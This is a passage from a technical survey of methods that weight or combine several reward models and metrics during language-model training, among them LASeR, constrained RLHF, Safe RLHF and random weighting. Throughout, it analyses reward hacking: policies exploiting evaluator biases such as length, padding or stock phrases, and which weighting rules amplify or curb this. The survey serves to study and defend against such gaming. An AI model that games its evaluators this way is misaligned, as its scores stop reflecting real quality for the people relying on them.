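LASeR's payoff measures how easily the policy learns a reward model's preferences. For each pair, the DPO loss is −log σ(m), where m grows as training raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a low loss indicates clear and consistent rankings, but consistent rankings can still be wrong. An evaluator that always prefers the shorter answer is easy to learn from, so m might reach 2, for a loss of 0.13. With a careful judge of mathematics, whose preferences depend on a single wrong step, m might reach only 0.2, for a loss of 0.60. LASeR would then favour the evaluator that judges by length.

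For reasoning tasks, the loss has a second term, which is low when the preferred answers are already probable under the policy. This favours reward models that prefer the answers the policy already tends to give. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the selector could wrongly favour a reward model built on the same base model as the policy.

They also tried setting the payoff to the correctness of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. Average accuracy fell to 73.87%, lower than when using each model in turn. This may be because the payoff is zero whenever both answers are right or both are wrong. The result suggests that low loss is a useful training signal, but it doesn't suggest that low loss identifies the more accurate reward models.

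Wu and Lu (2025), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, measured that accuracy directly with a different pool of four reward models. They replayed 2,939 pairs of answers with known preferences and recorded how often the selected model chose the preferred answer.

| Method of selection | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Random | 84.48% |
| LASeR | 85.54% |
| Wu and Lu's router, learning from training loss only | 85.68% |
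| Best single reward model | 87.65% |
| Wu and Lu's router, learning from labelled pairs only | 87.92% |
| Wu and Lu's router, learning from both | 88.23% |

Training loss alone was barely better than choosing at random, and nearly all of the router's advantage came from the 50,402 labelled pairs used to prepare it. In full training runs, LASeR also did worse than the best single reward model on all five benchmarks. Wu and Lu found that LinUCB often settled on one reward model after a few batches, which would leave the policy with a single evaluator to exploit.

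The evidence that LASeR resists gaming is indirect. Nguyen and colleagues checked its reasoning accuracy against known answers and found it 4.5 points higher than with fine-tuning alone, so any gaming was too mild to cancel the benefit of training. They did not measure whether quality would peak and then fall under heavier optimisation. When they added random noise to the scores, LASeR lost 0.55 points of accuracy at one noise level, against 1.6 for using each model in turn. This differs from gaming, because a policy cannot learn to exploit random noise as it can a consistent flaw.

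A consistent flaw in a reward model could even lead LASeR to select that model more often, because if the policy quickly learns to satisfy the model's bias, the loss falls and the selector's reward rises. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the method also needs at least one reward model in the pool whose scores correlate with human judgment on each item.

### Separate weights for different sentences

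Machine translation is a good place to test item-level weights because it has many automatic metrics and years of human scores. *Dynamic Meta-Metrics* (Zhang, Vasselli and colleagues, 2026) fitted combinations of metrics to human scores from 2021 to 2024 for translations from English into Czech, Chinese, Japanese and Ukrainian, then tested the combinations on data from 2025.

Their gate reads only the source sentence. It embeds the sentence and compares it with the centres of six clusters found in the training data. The hard version fits a separate combination for each cluster. The soft version uses the weights

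w(s) = w₀ + p₁(s)v₁ + … + p₆(s)v₆,

where w₀ is a common baseline, vₖ is the adjustment for cluster k, and pₖ(s) is larger the closer the sentence s is to that cluster's centre. The table gives the share of translation pairs that each combination ranked as people did, with all four languages trained together.

| Combination | Fixed | Separate for each cluster | Varying continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
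| Linear regression | 0.481 | 0.469 | 0.563 |
| Linear with non-negative weights | 0.567 | 0.563 | not tested |
| Small neural network | 0.576 | 0.573 | not tested |

Separate weights for each cluster helped none of the three. Continuous weights greatly improved linear regression, but only to about the level of the best single metric (0.562). Some of that improvement may have come from a penalty on large weights, which the continuous version had and the fixed one did not.

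The clusters did capture real differences between metrics. BLEU, which counts matching word sequences, received the largest weight in a cluster of very short segments, while the neural metric COMET received the largest weight in long literary passages. Zhang, Vasselli and colleagues suggest that clustering adds little new information because the neural network already infers such differences from the metric scores. Their test measures agreement with people and does not address metric interference, in which systems get inflated scores from the metrics they were tuned on.

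### Experts inside one reward model

A gate can also work inside a single reward model. In a mixture-of-experts network, some layers contain several parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a router selects which of them process each token. Fu and Xue (2026) warn in *UMM-RM* that this design can make gaming easier. Each expert learns from only part of the data, so it may rely on a superficial feature such as length. If the router keeps sending certain inputs to that expert, the policy can exploit that reliance.

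UMM-RM counters this with a shared expert that processes every token. Fu and Xue copy the relevant layers of an existing model into eight experts, one shared and seven routed, and train them on human preferences. The output of each such layer is

0.75 × (shared expert) + 0.25 × (weighted average of the selected routed experts).

They then average the experts' parameters into one ordinary network, keeping the shared expert's weight at 0.75 and fitting the other weights on 1,000 preference pairs. The finished model therefore has no gate, and it runs about four times as fast as an ensemble of four reward models.

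To test for reward hacking, Fu and Xue trained policies for 3,000 steps and tracked their scores from a larger "gold" reward model. With an ordinary reward model of 1.1 billion parameters, the gold score rose early and then collapsed. With UMM-RM, it peaked higher and declined less. When the router had selected six experts per token, the final policy beat one trained on a four-model average in 22.0% of comparisons and lost in 17.6%, with the rest tied. When it had selected four, the final policy won 11.8% of comparisons against the same baseline and lost 17.1%.

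Lowering the shared expert's weight to 0.1 brought reward hacking back, which fits the warning about specialised experts. Raising it to 0.9 gave the lowest final gold score of the four settings tested, so some specialisation seems to help. It is less clear that removing the gate helps, because with six selected experts the gold score peaked and then fell under the merged model but generally kept rising under the unmerged one. The gold model was trained on the same preference data as the models it was used to check, so it may have missed errors from those data.

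### The cost of finer weights

Fitting separate weights for each category of item requires separate labels for each category. A developer needs about 120 exact labels to weight two nearly equal evaluators, so six categories require about 720. Far fewer are enough when one evaluator is clearly noisier, so separate weights are worth fitting mainly where an evaluator is much worse at some tasks than at others. Such differences may be uncommon. *Who can we trust?* (2026), a study of panels of language-model judges, found that one reliability figure per judge was often sufficient across different aspects of quality.

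Weights fitted to one set of items can also fail on another. On eleven language pairs absent from the training data, using separate weights for each cluster lowered the accuracy of the non-negative translation combination from 0.536 to 0.513. Li and colleagues trained their system repeatedly, leaving out a different dataset each time. It beat a fixed jury on six of the seven omitted datasets but lost on the other, with a correlation of 0.63 against 0.68.

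The advantage of Wu and Lu's labelled router shrank sharply outside its training datasets. On new pairs from one of those datasets, it selected a correct reward model 90.3% of the time, while the best alternative, a majority vote, was right 83.2% of the time. On a different benchmark, the router scored 87.9% and the best single reward model scored 87.7%. Policy training also changes the items being judged, so a gate fitted beforehand may lose much of its advantage just as the policy begins to find the evaluators' faults.

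## Updating the weights by the progress of training

Hedge needs a steady supply of human labels. A developer can avoid much of this labelling by updating the weights from the policy's own scores, which training computes anyway. These scores measure how far the policy has progressed on each evaluator, but they don't indicate whether the evaluator is right. Using them helps against gaming only if the developer already knows roughly where each evaluator stops being reliable.

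### Stopping at the proxy point

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) build on the peak in target quality that Gao and colleagues found, and call an evaluator's score at that peak its proxy point. With a fixed weight, an extra point of score adds the same reward on both sides of the peak. Moskovitz and colleagues instead make each proxy point a constraint, so an evaluator's weight depends on whether the policy has reached it.

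Let vᵢ be the policy's average score from evaluator i, θᵢ that evaluator's proxy point, and v₀ the policy's average reward on a main objective. The problem is to maximise v₀ while keeping vᵢ ≥ θᵢ for every evaluator. In the most successful versions, the main objective is closeness to the starting model, measured as negative KL divergence, so the policy should move only as far as it must to reach the proxy points.

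The standard method for such problems combines the objective and the constraints in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L = v₀ + μ₁(v₁ − θ₁) + … + μₙ(vₙ − θₙ).

The multipliers μᵢ are weights that cannot be negative. Training changes the policy to raise L and changes the multipliers to lower it. If a score is below its threshold, vᵢ − θᵢ is negative and a larger μᵢ lowers L, so the pressure on the policy grows until the score recovers. If the score is above its threshold, L is lowest when μᵢ is zero. The derivative of L with respect to μᵢ is vᵢ − θᵢ, so a downhill step of size h gives

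μᵢ ← max(0, μᵢ + h(θᵢ − vᵢ)).

Suppose two evaluators have thresholds of 0.23 and 0.48, both multipliers are 0.5, and h = 2. The policy scores 0.18 on the first evaluator and 0.52 on the second. The first score is 0.05 below its threshold, so its multiplier rises to 0.60. The second is 0.04 above its threshold, so its multiplier falls to 0.42. If the scores stayed the same, the second multiplier would reach zero on the seventh step, and that evaluator would have no influence until its score fell below 0.48 again. The soft minimum also gives more weight to evaluators with low scores, but it does so separately for each output, while a multiplier responds to averages over many outputs.

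Multipliers can grow without limit, so Moskovitz and colleagues pass each one through the function σ from the preference model to get a weight between 0 and 1. With two evaluators, the main objective gets the weight 2 − σ(μ₁) − σ(μ₂). The three weights add up to 2, so halving them gives a mixture criterion that includes the main objective.

### Why a weight can become negative

A multiplier of zero removes the reward for a higher score, but the score may keep rising because training on a correlated evaluator pushes it up. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore also tried an equality constraint, vᵢ = θᵢ. When the score is too high, vᵢ − θᵢ is positive, and only a negative multiplier can make that term lower L. The update is the same as before without the floor at zero. In the example, ten steps at a score of 0.52 would take the second multiplier from 0.5 to −0.3, and the policy would then gain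 by lowering its score on that evaluator. (In practice they keep these multipliers between −1 and 1.)

An ordinary mixture criterion rules out negative weights, but beyond the proxy point a lower score should go with better answers. However, a policy could also lower its score in harmful ways. If an evaluator overrates padding, the policy can lose points by adding mistakes instead of cutting the padding. The main objective should favour cutting the padding if the starting model did not pad its answers.

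An equality constraint also makes a misplaced threshold more harmful. If quality peaks at 0.55 but the threshold is set at 0.48, an inequality constraint only stops rewarding progress past the threshold, while an equality constraint holds the policy below the peak.

### The dialogue experiment

Moskovitz and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to write the next line in human conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. They used two evaluators, METEOR and an intent score. METEOR compares a reply with the one in the transcript by matching words, synonyms and phrasing. The intent score is 1 if a classifier assigns both replies the same purpose, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise.

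They averaged six other automatic metrics as a stand-in for quality, three for closeness to the transcript's wording and three for variety. They chose a stand-in that would fall when a policy over-optimised either evaluator, and did not intend it as a model of human preferences. The experiment can therefore show whether constraints prevent that fall, but not whether people would prefer the resulting replies.

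To find the proxy points, they trained policies on one evaluator at a time, with no penalty for drift. Each time, the stand-in rose and then fell. They then fitted a surface that predicted the stand-in from both scores. Its highest point, at 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent, differed from the two peaks found separately. Thresholds set at this joint peak gave better results than thresholds set at the separate peaks. A developer who measures each evaluator's proxy point separately may therefore stop training in the wrong place when the evaluators are combined.

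The table compares the five main variants. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is a common reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| Variant | What the policy tries to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Maximise a fixed weighted sum of scores, with a drift penalty | Worse than μ-PPO and ξ-PPO |
| PPO-SAT | Minimise the squared distance from both proxy points, with fixed weights | Worse than μ-PPO and ξ-PPO |
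| All-PPO | Maximise the weighted sum while keeping each score at or below its proxy point | Stayed below the thresholds, but training was unstable |
| μ-PPO | Stay close to the starting model with each score at or above its proxy point | Second best, with intent rising past its threshold |
| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the starting model with each score exactly at its proxy point | Best by a small margin |

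Lowering the thresholds by 10% made quality rise faster at first but level off sooner, while raising them by 10% made the policy over-optimise both scores. When Moskovitz and colleagues trained for three times the length they had tuned the settings for, ξ-PPO remained more stable than PPO. This is an advantage over fixed weights, whose best values depend on when training stops.

### The cost in ground-truth queries

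The constrained methods need measurements of target quality to find the thresholds. Moskovitz and colleagues used ten training runs for this, the same number they allowed for tuning the fixed weights of PPO. Automatic metrics made the measurements almost free. If people had instead rated 100 replies after every ten policy updates, the ten runs of 100 updates each would have required 10,000 ratings.

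Moskovitz and colleagues also tested a search that needs only one training run. It starts with three pairs of thresholds, trains the policy to reach each pair, and measures quality there. It then replaces the worst pair with a new one, chosen based on the positions of the others, and repeats. This run performed well and took 256,000 training steps, compared with 1.28 million for ten ordinary runs. However, they warn that the range of reachable thresholds was small, so one of the starting pairs may already have been reasonable. They did not test more than two evaluators.

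Even well-placed thresholds constrain only the average score. A policy that scores 0.31 on half its answers by gaming them and 0.15 on the rest still averages 0.23. The main objective can also favour an exploit, because it pushes the policy to reach the threshold with as little change from the starting model as possible. If adding a stock phrase changes the policy less than writing better replies does, the policy will learn to add the phrase. The runs used to find the proxy points probably included such exploits, so the thresholds account for them to some extent. However, a larger policy might find new exploits that lower quality well before the score reaches the old threshold.

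### Moving weights compared with fixed ones

In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues used a multiplier, λ, to balance helpfulness against harmlessness. They trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model that gives more harmful answers higher scores, then required the average cost to stay below a limit. The policy update weights helpfulness by 1/(1 + λ) and low cost by λ/(1 + λ), so the two form an ordinary mixture.

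They update the logarithm of the multiplier:

log λ ← log λ + αλ × (average cost − limit).

This keeps λ positive, but it also makes a small multiplier slow to recover. If α is 0.04 and the cost is 2 points over the limit, one update raises λ from 1 to 1.083, but from 0.1 to only 0.1008. If the policy starts producing a new kind of harmful answer after a long safe period, the weight on harmlessness may take many updates to rise substantially.

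Dai and colleagues compared this method with seven fixed weights on the cost: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. They used GPT-4 to estimate how often each resulting model beat the starting model, Alpaca-7B, on helpfulness and on harmlessness. The two lowest and three highest weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the moving weight. This is good evidence that a moving weight can balance two goals better than a wide range of fixed ones. It is weaker evidence about gaming, because the reward and cost models measure different goals.

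Over three rounds of training, the share of answers that human labellers marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Each round also used new human labels, and the later rounds added prompts written to provoke harmful answers, so the moving weight can account for only part of the fall.

In one recent experiment, adding extra rewards reduced inconsistent reasoning more than adjusting their weights during training did. *Faithful GRPO* (2026) trained a model to reason about images. With a reward for the task alone, accuracy was about 65.2% and the rate of inconsistent reasoning was 26.1%. Adding rewards for consistency and for grounding in the image, with fixed weights, lowered that rate to 4.2% with almost no change in accuracy. Adaptive multipliers lowered it further, to 1.7%, and raised accuracy to 67.2%. That version also normalised each reward separately, so the multipliers may not account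 for all of the further improvement.

Normalising each reward separately matters more when the weights change during training. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used training algorithm, subtracts the average reward for answers to the same prompt from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of those rewards. Suppose two uncorrelated rewards each have a standard deviation of 1, the first has a fixed weight of 1, and the second has a multiplier of 2. Their weighted sum has a standard deviation of √5, so dividing by it reduces the first reward's effective weight to 0.45, even though the developer changed only the second reward's multiplier. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) identifies this effect and finds that the multipliers are more stable when the developer standardises each reward before adding them.

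### Oscillation

A multiplier grows as long as the score is below its threshold. It is largest when the score reaches the threshold, so the score overshoots. The multiplier then falls while the score is above the threshold, and the cycle repeats.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, show that this can get worse instead of dying out. In a simple version of their argument, x is the score minus its threshold and y is the multiplier minus its correct value. Each update changes them together:

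x ← x + hy,  y ← y − hx.

The new value of x² + y² is (1 + h²) times the old one, so the distance from the solution grows at every step. Smaller steps slow this growth but do not stop it. With h = 0.5, starting from x = −1 and y = 0, the multiplier rises for four steps. The score passes its threshold on the fourth step and later peaks 2.2 above it, more than twice the original shortfall.

In well-behaved problems, the average of the policies over the whole run still approaches the solution. But developers normally deploy the last policy, which may be at any point in the cycle. Moskovitz and colleagues saw large swings in a run of All-PPO and warn that averaging results over several runs can hide them. Overshooting is especially harmful in a defence against gaming, because the policy trains on inflated scores each time it passes a proxy point.

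Li and colleagues reduce the swings by predicting the next gap between score and threshold. In their experiments, they replace the current gap with twice the current gap minus the previous one. If the shortfall shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06, the multiplier changes as if the shortfall were only 0.02. If the shortfall then shrinks to 0.01, the predicted value is −0.04, so the multiplier starts to fall before the score reaches its threshold.

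A full version of the method, which makes predictions for both the policy and the multipliers, provably brings the last policy steadily closer to the solution when every update is exact. With a neural network and noisy updates, the last policy is guaranteed only to end up near the solution. Both results assume that some policy can satisfy all the constraints with some margin. The quality of the solution is also limited by the thresholds and evaluators that define it.

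To test the method, Li and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues had released. They chose step sizes large enough that ordinary multiplier updates would be unstable. The predictive version satisfied the safety constraint and ended with higher scores for both helpfulness and safety. The test shows better control of the scores, but it doesn't show whether the method resists gaming better, because the scores came from the same kind of reward and cost models that guided the training.

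### Rewarding progress on several objectives

Setting a threshold requires some knowledge of what score is high enough. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose two methods that do not need one. In their main experiments, they train Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Each reward is a rule that gives 0 or 1. The experiments test trade-offs between these goals and do not measure whether the model games a faulty evaluator.

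The first method gives a bonus when training produces a new combination of scores that no earlier checkpoint (a saved version of the policy) matched or beat on every objective. It measures progress by hypervolume, which for two objectives is the area of all the score pairs that at least one checkpoint matches or beats. A checkpoint with scores of 0.8 and 0.5 covers an area of 0.40. A second one with scores of 0.6 and 0.7 adds 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. If ΔH is the added area or volume, the method multiplies all rewards in the next step by

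0.5 + 1.5 tanh(ΔH).

Here the factor is 0.68, compared with 0.5 for a checkpoint that adds nothing. The bonus changes the size of the update but keeps the weights in the same proportions, so it cannot move influence away from an evaluator that the policy is gaming. In the usual form of GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation would cancel the bonus, unless the reward includes another term that the bonus does not multiply. With GRPO, reported accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0% and answers became shorter when accuracy had half the weight, but accuracy fell to 82.5% when the weights were equal.

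The second method does change the weights. Let Jᵢ be the policy's expected reward on objective i and ∇Jᵢ its gradient, the direction in parameter space that raises Jᵢ fastest. A small training step with weights w₁, …, wₙ changes the plain sum of all the objectives by an amount proportional to w₁I₁ + … + wₙIₙ, where

Iᵢ = ∇Jᵢ · (∇J₁ + … + ∇Jₙ).

This influence is large when objective i has a large gradient of its own and when that gradient points the same way as the others. Raising the weighted sum of influences, with a KL penalty for moving too far from the old weights, leads to the update

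wᵢ ← wᵢe^(cIᵢ) / (w₁e^(cI₁) + … + wₙe^(cIₙ)),

where c sets the speed. This has the same form as Hedge, with influence in place of the negative loss.

The table gives accuracy, average length in tokens and clarity for the gradient method and three sets of fixed weights. Each figure is an average over the best trade-offs found in training. REINFORCE and RLOO are two other reinforcement-learning algorithms.

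| Algorithm | Fixed, accuracy-focused | Fixed, equal | Fixed, efficiency-focused | Gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.6%, 831, 0.948 | 83.0%, 861, 0.960 | 83.5%, 842, 0.950 | 83.6%, 650, 0.980 |
| REINFORCE | 76.4%, 1,375, 0.830 | 76.0%, 1,336, 0.850 | 75.5%, 1,361, 0.825 | 80.2%, 1,202, 0.868 |
| RLOO | 81.5%, 1,100, 0.905 | 82.0%, 847, 0.937 | 83.0%, 824, 0.940 | 82.0%, 701, 0.980 |

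The gradient method clearly shortened answers without losing accuracy under GRPO, and improved all three measures under REINFORCE. But the fixed-weight results depend heavily on other training settings. With the settings used in the hypervolume experiments, GRPO with fixed efficiency-focused weights reached 83.7% accuracy, 650 tokens and a clarity of 0.970. This almost equals the best result in the table, so a developer might get much of the benefit by tuning the settings and keeping the weights fixed. Lu and colleagues also report limited gains with two other models, for which shorter answers always meant lower accuracy.

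During training, the weight on conciseness quickly fell from a third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy. The policy had learned early to be concise, and conciseness did little to help the other two objectives.

### Where each rule moves the weight

Conciseness lost weight because it was easy to satisfy and its reward could not rise above 1. The gradient method could instead raise the weight of an easily gamed reward model with no upper limit. Suppose two sound evaluators have gradients of length 0.5 that point the same way, and a third, which is easy to game, has a gradient of length 1 at right angles to them. Each sound evaluator has an influence of 0.5, and the third has an influence of 1. Starting from equal weights with c = 1, the third evaluator's weight rises to 0.45 after one update and, if the gradients stay the same, to 0.86 after five. The method would concentrate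 training on the exploit for as long as the exploit kept raising that evaluator's reward.

Another way to shift effort is to lower an evaluator's weight as its score nears the maximum. In *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) multiply each weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the average score as a fraction of its possible range and γ sets the strength of the effect. With γ = 1, a format reward at 95% of its range keeps 5% of its weight, while a correctness reward at 40% keeps 60%. This method improved correctness over GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics benchmarks.

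The table compares how the rules treat an evaluator that is easy to game.

| Rule | Weight moves towards | Effect on an evaluator that is easy to game |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | Evaluators with few errors on audited items | Loses weight once audits reveal the errors |
| Multiplier, score at or above a threshold | Evaluators whose thresholds the policy has not reached | Loses weight above the threshold, but its score can still rise |
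| Multiplier, score equal to a threshold | The same, with negative weights above the threshold | Training pushes its score back down |
| Discount near the maximum score | Evaluators with room left to improve | Loses weight as its score approaches the maximum |
| Gradient method | Evaluators with large gradients that agree with the rest | Can gain weight while its score is rising quickly |

Only Hedge uses the evaluators' accuracy during training. The multiplier rules rely on earlier measurements of quality, stored in the thresholds. The other two rules use no information about accuracy, so they cannot distinguish an evaluator that the policy has gamed from one that it has honestly satisfied. Once the policy has learned an exploit, lowering the gamed evaluator's weight stops rewarding the exploit but does not make the policy unlearn it. A negative weight or a drift penalty can do that.

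Moving weight towards unsatisfied evaluators risks favouring one that is hard to satisfy because it is noisy, broken or too strict. With a step size of 2 and a constant shortfall of 0.05, an unbounded multiplier grows by 0.1 at each update and reaches 10 after 100 updates. Wang and colleagues similarly warn that training may not be able to raise a reward further even when it is below the top of its scale.

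*What to Edit Next* (2026) describes a model that suggests image edits, six at a time. The model trains on five rewards, and the weights for length and diversity change during training. The developers cap the diversity weight because too much pressure for diversity can lead the model to game that reward by inventing unrelated objects just to make its suggestions differ.

### Practice in large laboratories

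The little public evidence about large laboratories suggests that they set weights by hand. Lu and colleagues list Kimi k1.5, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, among systems that combine rewards with fixed weights. OpenAI's account of the withdrawn GPT-4o update describes a reward signal that the company added between versions, not weights that changed automatically during a training run.

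The drift penalty is an exception. According to Moskovitz and colleagues, developers commonly adjust it during PPO training, using a rule that Daniel Ziegler and colleagues introduced in 2019. The rule raises the penalty when the policy's KL divergence is above a target and lowers it when the divergence is below, with a limit on the size of each change. The penalty therefore behaves like a multiplier on a constraint. Adjusting it is safer than shifting weight between evaluators, because the developer can compute the divergence directly instead of relying on a fallible judge of quality.

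Multipliers also work for other quantities that a developer can measure exactly. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) uses a separate multiplier for each spending budget. Each multiplier rises when the agent exceeds that budget more often than permitted and falls when it does so less often.

When no evaluator in the mixture penalises an exploit, changing the weights may not be enough. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) add new penalties during training instead. A language model periodically checks the policy's answers for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. It writes a penalty for each habit, and a judge applies the penalties to every later answer. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone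 kept raising its score but eventually lowered results on outside benchmarks. With the added penalties, training could continue for longer and those results improved. The benefit remained even after Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on the discovered habits.

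## Keeping the weights secret or random

Changing the weights might also deter gaming because the policy cannot predict them. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, trace this idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study every part of a subject if they did not know which parts the examiners would test. Whether the same method works on a trained policy depends on what the policy maximises.

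### Why random weights act like fixed ones

Suppose the developer draws weights W₁, …, Wₙ at random for each answer, with averages w₁, …, wₙ, and the draw does not depend on the answer. Writing E for the average over draws, the expected score of answer y is

E[W₁r₁(y) + … + Wₙrₙ(y)] = w₁r₁(y) + … + wₙrₙ(y).

This is the score under the fixed weights w. A policy that maximises its expected score therefore has the same objective in both cases.

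If the developer scores each answer with one evaluator picked at random, the trick that changes five scores by +10, −1, −1, −1 and −1 gains 10 points a fifth of the time and loses 1 point otherwise. Its average gain is 1.2 points, the same as with fixed equal weights.

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir prove the equivalent result for multi-step decisions. Any fixed policy's expected total reward is a linear function of the rewards it can collect, so when those rewards are uncertain, the policy with the best expected total is the one that is optimal for the average of the possible rewards. Demski's objection to averaging imperfect measures therefore applies equally to drawing one of them at random.

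Lin, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Reasonable Effectiveness of Random Weighting*, trained models on several tasks at once and redrew the task weights at random at every step. This adds noise to each update, but the average update is the same as with fixed weights. Their analysis suggests that the noise may slow training but help the model avoid solutions that generalise poorly, and random weights outperformed equal ones on image and language tasks. The noise might also make some exploits harder to learn, but this is speculation, because the experiments did not involve gaming.

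The equivalence also requires the policy to commit to an answer before the draw, but best-of-K selects the answer afterwards. If a developer picks one of five independent evaluators at random for each prompt, their errors no longer cancel. In the earlier example with 32 answers, this would raise the expected regret from 0.18 to 0.61.

### Why risk aversion matters

Suppose the weights on two evaluators are (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal chance. An agent can put all its effort into the first evaluator and score 1 and 0, or split its effort and score 0.5 on each. Both choices give an average weighted score of 0.5. But if the agent's utility is the square root of its weighted score, focusing gives an expected utility of ½√1 + ½√0 = 0.5, while splitting gives √0.5 ≈ 0.71. The agent prefers to split its effort because it is risk-averse, meaning that it values an extra point more when its score is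 low.

A developer can create the same incentive without randomness by setting the score to ½√r₁ + ½√r₂. An agent that cares only about its average score will then also prefer balance.

The soft minimum is another example. Suppose an agent has utility −e^(−br), where b measures its risk aversion, and the developer picks evaluator i with probability wᵢ. The agent values this gamble as much as a certain score M for which

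e^(−bM) = w₁e^(−br₁) + … + wₙe^(−brₙ).

Solving for M gives the soft minimum. Training an ordinary policy on the soft minimum therefore gives it the same incentives that random weights would give a risk-averse agent. This approach also has the soft minimum's drawbacks, such as its sensitivity to each evaluator's zero point.

### An economic model of hidden incentives

Ederer and colleagues model an employer who pays a worker to do two tasks and benefits most when the worker does both. One task is c times as burdensome to the worker per unit of effort as the other, with c greater than 1, and only the worker knows which. Gaming means neglecting the more burdensome task. A developer is in a similar position to the employer when it does not know which evaluator will be easiest for a policy to exploit.

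If x₁ is the effort on the easier task and x₂ the effort on the harder one, the worker's total cost is ½(x₁ + cx₂)². The employer sees only a noisy measure of effort on each task. Under transparent linear pay, the worker knows the rate for each measure in advance. If the rates are equal, the worker does only the easier task.

If one task is c times as hard for the worker as the other, paying c times as much for it would make the worker willing to do both, but the employer does not know which task the worker finds harder. If the employer offers a contract for each possibility, the worker picks the one that pays more for the easier task. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of transparent linear contracts can get both types of worker to do both tasks.

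The opaque alternative is a coin toss whose result the worker learns only after doing the work. One task earns a rate β and the other earns kβ, where k is between −1 and 1. Take k = 0, so that only one task pays. A worker who puts g more effort into the cheap task earns βg less when the coin favours the costly one. If the worker has constant risk aversion a, an extra unit of pay is worth e^(aβg) times as much in that case. At the best balance this factor equals c, so

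g = (log c)/(aβ).

For example, let c = 1.2 and β = 1. With a = 4, the worker puts 0.23 units of effort into the easier task and 0.19 into the harder one. With a = 1, the split is 0.31 and 0.12. When a is below about 0.4, the worker does only the easier task, as under transparent pay with equal rates.

The employer has to compensate the worker for risk, which comes partly from the coin toss and partly from noise in the measures. Equal transparent rates spread the worker's pay over two measures, while the coin toss with k = 0 ties it to one. If the noise in the two measures is independent, the coin toss at least doubles the compensation needed for noise at the same cost of effort. Raising k spreads the noise better but weakens the incentive to balance effort.

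Transparent pay is better if the employer already knows which task the worker prefers, or if the worker is not risk-averse enough to do both under the coin toss. It is also better if the employer's preference for balance is no stronger than the worker's preference between tasks. Opacity is more likely to be better when the employer values balance highly and the worker only slightly prefers one task. Strong risk aversion also favours opacity, as do measurement errors that are small or highly correlated. In the limiting cases that Ederer and colleagues analyse, opacity lets the employer do almost as well as if it knew the worker's preference.

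These comparisons cover only pay that is linear after the coin flip. Ederer and colleagues note that a transparent nonlinear contract could give the worker the same incentives at lower cost. They set such contracts aside because people find them hard to understand. This reason probably does not apply to a trained policy, which can respond to a reward formula without understanding it.

### What might carry over to a trained policy

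Any conclusion about AI training has to be inferred from the model. Standard reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so it lacks the risk aversion that makes the coin toss work. Even risk aversion would not help if every score were 0 or 1. Ederer and colleagues make this point about an earlier economic model in which each task either succeeds or fails. Effort then changes the probability of success but not the size of the reward, and expected utility is linear in the probabilities.

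Some training methods respond nonlinearly to rewards, which could have an effect similar to risk aversion. GRPO, for example, standardises rewards within the group of answers to one prompt. Suppose half the answers in a group use the +10 trick and the rest score 0 with every evaluator. Under fixed equal weights, the answers with the trick score 1.2 and the others score 0, so standardising gives them rewards of +1 and −1. If the developer instead picks one evaluator at random for the whole group, the trick earns +1 when that evaluator is the one that overrates it and −1 when it is any of the other four. The average is −0.6, so training discourages the trick.

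Again, the randomness is unnecessary. Standardising each evaluator's scores within the group and then averaging them, as *GDPO* does, also gives −0.6. Capping individual rewards could have a similar effect, because a cap shrinks a rare gain of 10 points more than frequent losses of 1.

If the developer keeps each random set of weights for many updates, the policy can learn to exploit the current set before the next one is drawn. Its outputs then depend on the weights, so random weights are no longer equivalent to fixed ones, but the difference may make gaming easier rather than harder.

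Ederer and colleagues find that agents balance their effort more when the employer chooses the weights in the pay formula after seeing the outputs than when a coin toss decides them. The employer picks whichever formula costs less, so neglecting a task makes that task more likely to determine the pay. When k = 0, this amounts to the minimum rule, which pays for the lower of the two measures and gives even a risk-neutral agent a reason to balance its effort.

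### Manheim's case for unpredictable measures

Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, recommends secrecy, random weights and choosing measures afterwards as ways to make gaming harder or less rewarding, though each has drawbacks. Manheim was also the commenter who defended both mixtures and randomising against Demski's objection.

Manheim's example is a system that equates human happiness with endorphins and so fills the universe with drugged rats. Suppose instead that the score has a 50% chance of coming from a different measure of happiness. Lives that people would recognise as happy also involve endorphins, so they can do well on both measures. If the rats score 100 on endorphins and 0 on the other measure, while happy lives score 80 and 90, the averages are 50 and 85. But if the rats score 200 on endorphins, their average rises to 100 and the system still prefers them. Manheim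 concedes that neither mixing nor randomising can make up for a bad enough measure.

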